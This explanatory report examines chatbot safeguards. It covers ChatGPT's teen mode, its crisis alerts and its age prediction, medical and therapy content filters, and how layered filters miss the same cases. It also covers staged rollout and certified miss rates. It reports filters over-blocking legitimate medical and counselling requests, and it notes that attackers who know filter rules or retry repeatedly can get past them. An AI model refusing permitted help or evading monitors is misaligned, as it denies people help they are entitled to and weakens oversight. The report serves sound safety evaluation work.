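ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), so even 0.15% of them is more than 1.5 million people.

The live-use figures are estimates based on OpenAI's own definitions of a good answer. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly alter the results because these conversations are so rare. It also warns that its detection system has to accept some false alarms.

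The clinicians judged more than 1,800 answers to difficult prompts. Their baseline was GPT-4o, an older model, whereas the other before-and-after figures use the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. This is only moderate agreement, because two people labelling at random would agree on 50% if half of the answers were undesirable.

The automated tests showed the largest gains but are the weakest guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that language models graded the tests and that the test cases came from situations its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way lowers the old model's score by design. On two self-harm tests that predate the August model's launch, the pass rate rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. Failures fell by 47% and 44%, which is close to the clinicians'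 results and probably a better estimate of the improvement on difficult cases.

### Graded answers and harm to users

None of these figures measures whether a user called a crisis line, told a friend or came to harm. Better answers are a good reason to expect less harm, but a person in crisis may ignore good advice, and the published grades can't show how often that happens.

Court cases concern what happened to people, but they have so far established little about long conversations. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes seven lawsuits against OpenAI over psychological harm in 2025. By October 2026 there were at least a dozen, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). According to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed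 to suicide and psychosis and that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards. These remain allegations. Even with a full transcript of what ChatGPT wrote, a court would still have to decide whether a different answer would have changed the outcome.

Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* reports that European regulators have opened inquiries into whether AI systems adequately protect children, but an open inquiry doesn't establish that they fail to. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. That order concerns Facebook and Instagram, so it isn't evidence of how often ChatGPT fails.

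The best evidence that long conversations are riskier is OpenAI's own acknowledgement, reported in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation continues. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability on a set of deliberately difficult long conversations.

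### Settings and alerts for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for users aged 13 to 17 into a single teen mode. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promises more caution about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, along with reminders to take breaks. ChatGPT should also not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. Fortune (2026) reports that parents can block use at certain hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm or disordered eating, but only if parent and teenager both agree to link their accounts.

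Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that needed one. Fowler reports that it named a hotline in 23% of these cases, down from 33%, and referred the user to a specific kind of professional in 58%, down from 68%. It encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before the launch.

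Teen mode may not have caused the fall, because the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges this, and it didn't measure how well its graders agreed. The missed referrals after the launch are a problem whatever the cause. The institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it receives money from industry, including some companies whose products it tests.

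Testers also posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. They wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent account received an alert. In longer tests, on accounts with weeks of such conversations, parent accounts received four alerts. Those sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious message, and those sent after it came within an hour.

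The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This is possible, but the test doesn't establish it. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts (the institute doesn't say how many) had been linked for longer, so the delay can't explain every failure. The new accounts were also free, while the institute's two published examples of alerts came from a paid account. A larger test could distinguish these explanations. Under any of them, a parent who links accounts during a crisis could still miss an alert that evening.

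An alert can also make things worse. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure, but an alert to that father could have endangered a real child. A teenager in her position can refuse to link accounts, but then nobody receives an alert. A safer design would let her name another adult or let a trained reviewer choose whom to contact.

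### Blocking medical questions

In medicine, changing the answer has a measurable advantage over blocking it. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 high-risk medical queries on subjects such as overdose, covert poisoning and suicide, many of them disguised as professional questions. They ran four filters on these queries and on 1,000 harmless questions from a collection based on American medical licensing exams.

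| Filter | High-risk queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's general moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

The ShieldGemma result is inconsistent, because the paper also gives a count of 1,044 blocked queries, which is 94.9% of 1,100. Another of its results suggests that the percentage is right. Li and colleagues scored answers for safe helpfulness, meaning useful advice without dangerous detail, and a bare block scores zero. Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.2 out of 100 without a filter. With ShieldGemma in front of it, only the queries that got through could add to the score:

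if 56 got through: 56 ÷ 1,100 × 96.2 = 4.9

if 16 got through: 16 ÷ 1,100 × 96.2 = 1.4

The reported score is 1.3, so ShieldGemma probably blocked about 1,084 queries. Granite Guardian's count of 1,063 is also too low for its percentage. The appendix gives lower false alarm rates than the main text, including 1.3% for ShieldGemma, so small differences between the filters mean little.

Blocking can also make a model much less helpful. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the high-risk queries, or about 18. Llama Guard reduced this to about one, but it cut safe helpfulness from 96.2 to 1.3 because nearly everybody got a bare refusal instead of safe advice. Filtering was much more worthwhile for OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model whose unsafe answers fell from 61.8% to 0.1%. Without a filter, GPT-5.3 gave 0.2% unsafe answers and had a helpfulness score of 99.7, although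 the grader was another OpenAI model and may have favoured it.

A builder can avoid much of this loss by having the filter trigger a careful answer or a prewritten message with a crisis number. The model that writes the careful answer needs testing too. One medical version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the queries, so specialist training can make a model less suitable for a person in danger.

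### Therapy transcripts and the cost of silence

People who seek help often have to mention the subjects that filters look for, so filters may interrupt them. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 258 transcripts of real counselling sessions through three moderation systems. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2%, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers much of what counsellors normally do. A counselling application could ignore flags in that category.

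Over-blocking was therefore less common than the researchers' concern about guardrails would suggest, and the larger problem was missed harm. OpenAI's service caught 9% of the counsellors' responses that people had labelled as harmful or inappropriate, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. A small model that the researchers trained for the task caught 51%. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless responses that a filter lets through. The false alarm rates follow from it:

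false alarm rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × balanced accuracy

Llama Guard = 1 + 0.343 − 2 × 0.509 = 33%

specially trained model = 1 + 0.514 − 2 × 0.582 = 35%

Llama Guard thus flagged harmful and harmless responses almost equally often. The specially trained model did better, but it would still interrupt a third of harmless ones. The figures are not fully consistent, since a filter that flagged a third of both kinds couldn't have flagged only 28% overall. The test covers a moderation service that developers can add to their products, not the answers ChatGPT would have given these clients.

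Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly cautious or dismissive replies can damage the trust that therapy depends on. Someone who has waited weeks to mention suicidal thoughts may take a refusal as a sign not to mention them again. People who talk about disability could be affected more often, because some filters mistake such speech for self-harm. But the study couldn't measure these effects, because the filters weren't running when the clients spoke.

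### Estimating a user's age

Teen settings don't help a teenager whom the application treats as an adult. ChatGPT applies them to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 at sign-up, and since January 2026 it has also estimated users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics that a user discusses. If the age estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teen settings.

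The age-prediction system still mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so it could misclassify up to 12 million of them, though fewer if many had given their real age. Even if the system misjudged only 2% of roughly 900 million adults, 18 million of them would get the teen settings.

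Fowler describes a test that used adult ChatGPT accounts to send about 1,000 prompts over a week with hints that the user was a teenager, such as questions about puberty and locker combinations. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term habits, and the testers may have been active at hours typical of adults, but neither reason excuses ignoring a plainly stated age.

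A teenager mistaken for an adult loses protection and may not want to correct the mistake. An adult in teen mode can notice the restrictions and appeal, which is a good argument for applying teen settings when a user's age is in doubt. But to appeal, the adult must send a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country, to an outside company, Persona. This is harder for people without accepted documents, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some users resent having to give more personal details because a chatbot misjudged them.

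OpenAI replies that verification is optional for most users, that Persona deletes the images within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. This addresses much of the worry about stored documents, but it helps less with objections to the analysis of users' habits, because the way to stop it is to verify their age.

The city can avoid most of this by having the housing assistant use the birth date on a logged-in tenant's claim instead of guessing their age. For anonymous visitors, the assistant can give the same careful answer and crisis number to anyone who seems to be in danger, whatever their age.

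## Combining safeguards and measuring their effect after release

Several of the housing assistant's safeguards could catch the same harmful answer. If the content filter misses advice to hide a lodger, the citation check may reject it, or a caseworker may find it in a sample. This backup is less useful if the safeguards often miss the same conversations.

### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose the city adds a second filter with the same error rates as the first, a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and blocks anything that either filter flags. If their errors are independent:

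harmful conversations that pass both = 200 × 10% × 10% = 2

harmless conversations that at least one flags = 99,800 × (1 − 0.99²) = 99,800 × 1.99% = 1,986

But if the second filter also misses half of the 20 harmful conversations that the first one misses, 10 get through instead of 2. Overlap does reduce the total number of false alarms. If the filters share half of their false alarms, together they flag 1,497 harmless conversations instead of 1,986.

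Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two safeguards' separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each safeguard misses 10% of cases, both miss the same case 1% of the time when ρ is 0 and about 5% of the time when ρ is 0.44.

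Even if its errors are independent of the first filter's, a second filter produces far more false alarms for each harmful answer it stops. It stops 18 more harmful answers but flags 988 more harmless conversations, or 55 for each extra harmful answer stopped, compared with 5.5 for the first filter. If the city considers a harmful answer 50 times as bad as a lost legitimate one, letting the second filter block conversations too does slightly more harm than good. The city could instead block only when both filters flag a conversation. With independent errors, this would cut false alarms to about 10 a month but let 38 harmful answers through.

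### Why filters miss the same conversations

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much safeguards' misses overlap, using 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Two Claude models acting as filters each missed 10.5% of the 560. They both missed the same 29 dangerous actions, about half of each model's misses, compared with about 6 if their errors had been independent. Misses overlapped about as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

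A set of 174 text-matching rules combined much better with a model. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the Claude models missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% passed both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of safeguard, though the project's developers had adjusted the rules after seeing some of the test cases. The rules missed 52.9% on cases about cloud software, which they weren't written for. On another team's test set, the errors of rules and models overlapped considerably more. Nobody was trying to get past the safeguards in these tests, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them.

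Models probably make some of the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in mistakes between models that share a developer or a basic design, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

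Combining more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote may explain some of that gap.

Filters can also overlap simply because some conversations are hard for everyone. Suppose that 160 of the 200 harmful conversations are easy and each filter misses 2.5% of them, while the other 40 are hard and each filter misses 40%. Each filter still misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the number that pass both is:

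160 × 2.5% × 2.5% + 40 × 40% × 40% = 6.5

That is more than three times the 2 expected from the overall rates. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between most safeguards on one model and 34% on another. Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty. Neither study could establish whether the rest came from shared design.

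The city therefore needs to test the safeguards together. Yang found that extra rules for cloud software cut the miss rate of the rules alone by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three models had let through. The miss rate also depends on how the city counts escalations. One model sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if nobody reviews them.

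### When safeguards interfere with each other

Retrieved documents can change a filter's verdict even when they are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as filters on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Adding five passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the filters judged answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed. People checked 150 of these changes and found that 64% were for the worse.

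A single retrieved passage changed many verdicts, and adding more made little difference. Sets of five randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts. The paper's conclusion refers to a single irrelevant document, but the experiments tested a single document and irrelevant documents separately.

With harmless questions, most of the changes in verdict were corrections. The passages seem to push filters towards "safe", much as a higher threshold would. Telling the filters to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five question filters, a larger share of the changes were for the worse.

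Hiding the passages from the filter is not a complete remedy, because some checks need them. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) organised an application's safeguards around four decisions: whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to ground an answer, and whether to release the answer. They then removed the connections between these decisions but kept the safeguards.

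Without the retrieved passages, the final check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5% on 200 examples. It blocked 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%, but the answers it released were about as faithful to the passages as before, so the damage was mostly over-blocking. For the housing assistant, the results from She and from Zhou together suggest giving the harm filter only the question and the answer, and giving the passages to the separate model that checks citations.

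Zhou and colleagues also let the prompt check record its rejections without enforcing them. The share of harmful requests that the system stopped then fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, which is the share the rest of the system could catch alone.

Another of their tests shows how one safeguard can make another look useless. With both the prompt and answer checks, one of 400 harmful prompts succeeded (0.25%), and removing the answer check didn't change that. Without the prompt check, the answer check cut successful attacks from 16.5% to 6.75%. A team that tested the answer check only in combination with the prompt check might have discarded a useful backup.

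The extra protection also blocked many legitimate requests. In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, adding SAFESHIELD to the model raised the share of harmful prompts stopped from 69.0% to 88.0%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts let through from 98.5% to 89.5%. At those rates, the housing assistant would stop 38 more harmful conversations a month and about 9,000 more harmless ones. The tests used a small model with 4 billion parameters, so a stronger model might benefit less from the added protection.

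Combining safeguards can cause refusals that none of them would cause alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one, but the combined system refused 83. Two of the safeguards change the model's input, which affects both its answer and what later safeguards receive.

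### Delay, cost and outages

A small classifier adds little delay. In Abdulkadir (2025), *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, one took about 0.1 seconds, while the model took about 8 seconds to write an answer. Checks that generate more text take much longer. SAFESHIELD, for instance, writes several versions of an answer and compares them. It averaged only 0.3 seconds on harmful prompts because its prompt check ended most of those conversations early. Tenants would wait longer for answers to legitimate questions, which go through every stage.

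The city can run independent checks at the same time, so the tenant waits only for the slowest. It can also save computation by checking fewer answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests an arrangement that blocks prompts with high scores, allows those with low scores, and checks the answers only for prompts in between.

Repairing an answer takes more work than blocking it. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested two ways to repair 426 answers that had failed a product's quality test. Asking the model to try again, up to three times, fixed 49.1% of them. Having a specially instructed model rewrite the answers fixed 96.9%, but their usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The researchers developed the product and used its scores to decide what counted as fixed.

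The city must also decide what happens if a filter stops working. The application can fail closed, which means stopping safely, or fail open, which means sending answers unchecked. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) advises applications to fail closed and log the failure, and recommends simulating an outage before release.

Failing closed, which means refusing to answer or act when the filter is down, is clearly right for weapons questions and for tools that can stop a payment. The case is weaker for ordinary housing questions. The assistant handles about 139 conversations in an average hour, and the filter prevents about 0.25 seriously harmful answers in that time. Shutting down for that hour would block far more legitimate answers than harmful ones, unless attackers were waiting for the outage. A better compromise is to switch to answers that benefits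 officers have already written, hold all forms, and have ordinary software display the telephone and crisis numbers.

### Silent running and staged release

A new filter should first run on live traffic without blocking anything, as Uber's did in shadow mode. Caseworkers can read the flagged conversations to estimate the share of false alarms, and a random sample of the rest to look for ones the filter missed. This doesn't make the application more dangerous, but it doesn't show how tenants react to a block.

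The city can then enforce the filter's decisions for a small share of tenants and expand in stages. Where a full randomised trial isn't feasible, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends both silent running and limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance. For example, the city might stop if the filter blocks more than 2% of conversations or if any message from a tenant in danger goes unanswered.

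A clean result at an early stage proves less than it seems to. Suppose caseworkers read 3,000 conversations and find no seriously harmful answers. The highest rate that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

At that rate, the assistant would still give 100 harmful answers a month, half as many as without safeguards. A quick way to get the same bound is to divide 3 by the number of trials. To rule out a rate above 0.02%, about what the filter in the running example leaves, the city would need 15,000 conversations without a failure. Reading them would take 1,000 hours, and a filter with exactly that rate would probably fail the test, since about three of the conversations would be harmful.

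### Randomised comparison

Suppose the city randomly assigns conversations to versions with and without a safeguard, and wants to detect a fall in harmful answers from 0.2% to 0.1%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real:

conversations per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

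The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The assistant would have enough traffic in two weeks, but reading 47,000 conversations to find the harmful answers would occupy 21 caseworkers for a month. The time needed for review is therefore a bigger obstacle than a lack of users.

It would be better to assign each tenant to a group than each conversation, because a tenant whose question is blocked could otherwise ask again and land in the other group. But several conversations with one tenant aren't independent, so the city would need a somewhat larger sample.

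Small samples can leave a promising result unclear. When Verma and colleagues checked an agent's text before it could use a tool, unsafe actions fell from 10.6% to 8.1%, with a p-value of 0.060. They report 1,600 runs per arm, but the rates for each model are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests that only 1,000 runs per arm were counted. A sample of 1,000 also fits the p-value better. By the same formula, detecting a fall of this size takes about 2,100 runs per arm, so the test was too small either way.

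A trial also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the safeguard. Abdulkadir used the same classifier to block answers and to score the results, and acknowledges that this hides the classifier's blind spots. 90% of jailbreaks still counted as successful even though the filter replaced every answer it scored at 0.5 or above with a refusal. The classifier was probably judging many of the refusals harmful because of the prompts they followed.

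### Monitoring, incidents and rollback

After release, the city should keep measuring blocks, appeals and wrong answers separately for each group of tenants. Changes take longer to detect in small groups. Detecting the same fall from 0.2% to 0.1% among dialect speakers alone would require 47,000 of their conversations, which is more than two months' traffic.

Tenants' reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, especially if every answer comes with a simple way to report a problem. But like appeals, they miss errors that tenants don't notice, so they can't replace random samples. Reports may also fall only because people have given up on reporting problems.

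When somebody finds a serious error, reviewers should use the log to trace it through each safeguard. If the assistant told a tenant to hide her son's arrival, for example, they need to know whether the filter gave the answer a low score, timed out, or flagged it for a caseworker who released it, because each failure needs a different fix. They should then add the case to the tests that every later version must pass.

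The log should record which model answered each request, because the model can change without warning. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field in the response. A city that didn't record this field might look to its own documents or users to explain a sudden rise in misses.

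Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. *AURA* (2026) describes a system for improving product recommendations that stores each version of its prompts, so engineers can restore an old one without redeploying the software. The engineers also compare results with past baselines before a model upgrade. The city should decide in advance who can order a rollback, and should practise doing one. A rollback can't restore a model that its supplier has withdrawn, or recall a form that has already stopped a tenant's payment.

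### Certifying a miss rate

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for instructions that make a general model work as a filter with a miss rate below a chosen limit. This is a stronger statement than an ordinary test score provides.

In the simpler version, software writes 20 sets of instructions using one collection of examples, then tests them on attacks from another. For each set, it calculates an upper bound on the true miss rate, allowing for the chance that one of the 20 may do well by luck. Among the sets whose bound is below the limit, it chooses the one that lets through the most harmless messages. If no set qualifies, it certifies none, as happened in four of twelve prompt-injection tests. A second version uses the results to improve the instructions, but restricts what it can learn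 from the test examples so that it can't simply fit the instructions to them. It found certifiable instructions in all twelve tests.

The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the chosen filter's miss rate on new attacks drawn from the same mix will be below the limit. In tests with limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, every certified filter stayed within its limit on fresh data. With GPT-5.4 mini on one set of injection attacks, tightening the limit from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless messages let through from 89% to 78%.

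Stricter limits on missed attacks require many more test examples. With 20 candidates and a 10% chance of error, a filter that missed no attacks in testing would need 51 test attacks to certify a 10% limit and about 530 to certify a 1% limit.

The certificate applies only while the attacks, the users and the model stay the same. Suppose a filter misses 5% of plain attacks and 50% of disguised ones. If 10% of the test attacks are disguised, its overall miss rate is 9.5%, within a 10% limit. If attackers later disguise 60% of their attacks, its miss rate rises to 32%, although the filter hasn't changed. Jawad and colleagues also didn't examine differences between groups.

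Attackers who adapt are a further problem because they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. In the researchers' own test of repeated attacks, the strictest certified filter missed no more than 7% after 100 attempts, while a filter chosen without a limit missed 80% after 40. This result is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attacks.

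If two filters are each certified to fail at most 10% of the time, the certified limit on both failing together is also 10%, not 1%, unless someone has shown that their errors are independent. For safeguards that protect against different failures, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds the failure probabilities, which doesn't require independence. Three safeguards that each work 99% of the time therefore all work at once at least 97% of the time. The paper lists changing conditions after release as an unsolved problem.

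### Unpublished results and unprotected groups

Published trials of guardrails on live users seem to be rare, even though companies have far more traffic than a city and randomised comparisons are routine in software development. Companies also often omit essential numbers from the results they publish. Uber's guardrail team gave live error rates without the number of cases they were based on, and OpenAI gave percentage improvements without the starting rates.

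The reasons companies withhold data on their safeguards are partly guesswork. Harmful answers are rare and expensive to label, and conversations contain private information. Details of what a filter misses could help attackers, and a count of harmful answers could help people suing the company. A company also has little to gain from publishing a trial in which its safeguard made no difference. Despite most of these concerns, it could still publish total counts with their margins of error, or let an outside auditor check the data.

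The ethical objection to a trial is more serious. In the comparison above, tenants without the safeguard would receive about 47 seriously harmful answers, roughly 23 more than they would with it. Such a trial is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps overall, since it also blocks legitimate answers. It would be indefensible to withhold a crisis response that experts already have good reason to think protects people.

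The city often doesn't need an unprotected group. Silent running already shows which answers a blocking filter would have stopped, and reviewers can judge those answers directly. Randomisation is more useful for learning what tenants do after a block, such as whether they rephrase the question, telephone the office or miss a payment. To learn this, the city could compare two safeguards on the 838 conversations a month that score between the middle and high thresholds. It could randomly send half to a caseworker and give the rest an answer that benefits officers wrote in advance. No tenant would receive an unchecked answer that the filter had flagged.

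If the city can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, it can choose the order of districts at random. It can then compare benefit records from districts that have the safeguard with records from those still waiting, without anyone having to read tens of thousands of conversations. Every district eventually gets the safeguard, and the city can end the comparison early if the results show clear harm or benefit.
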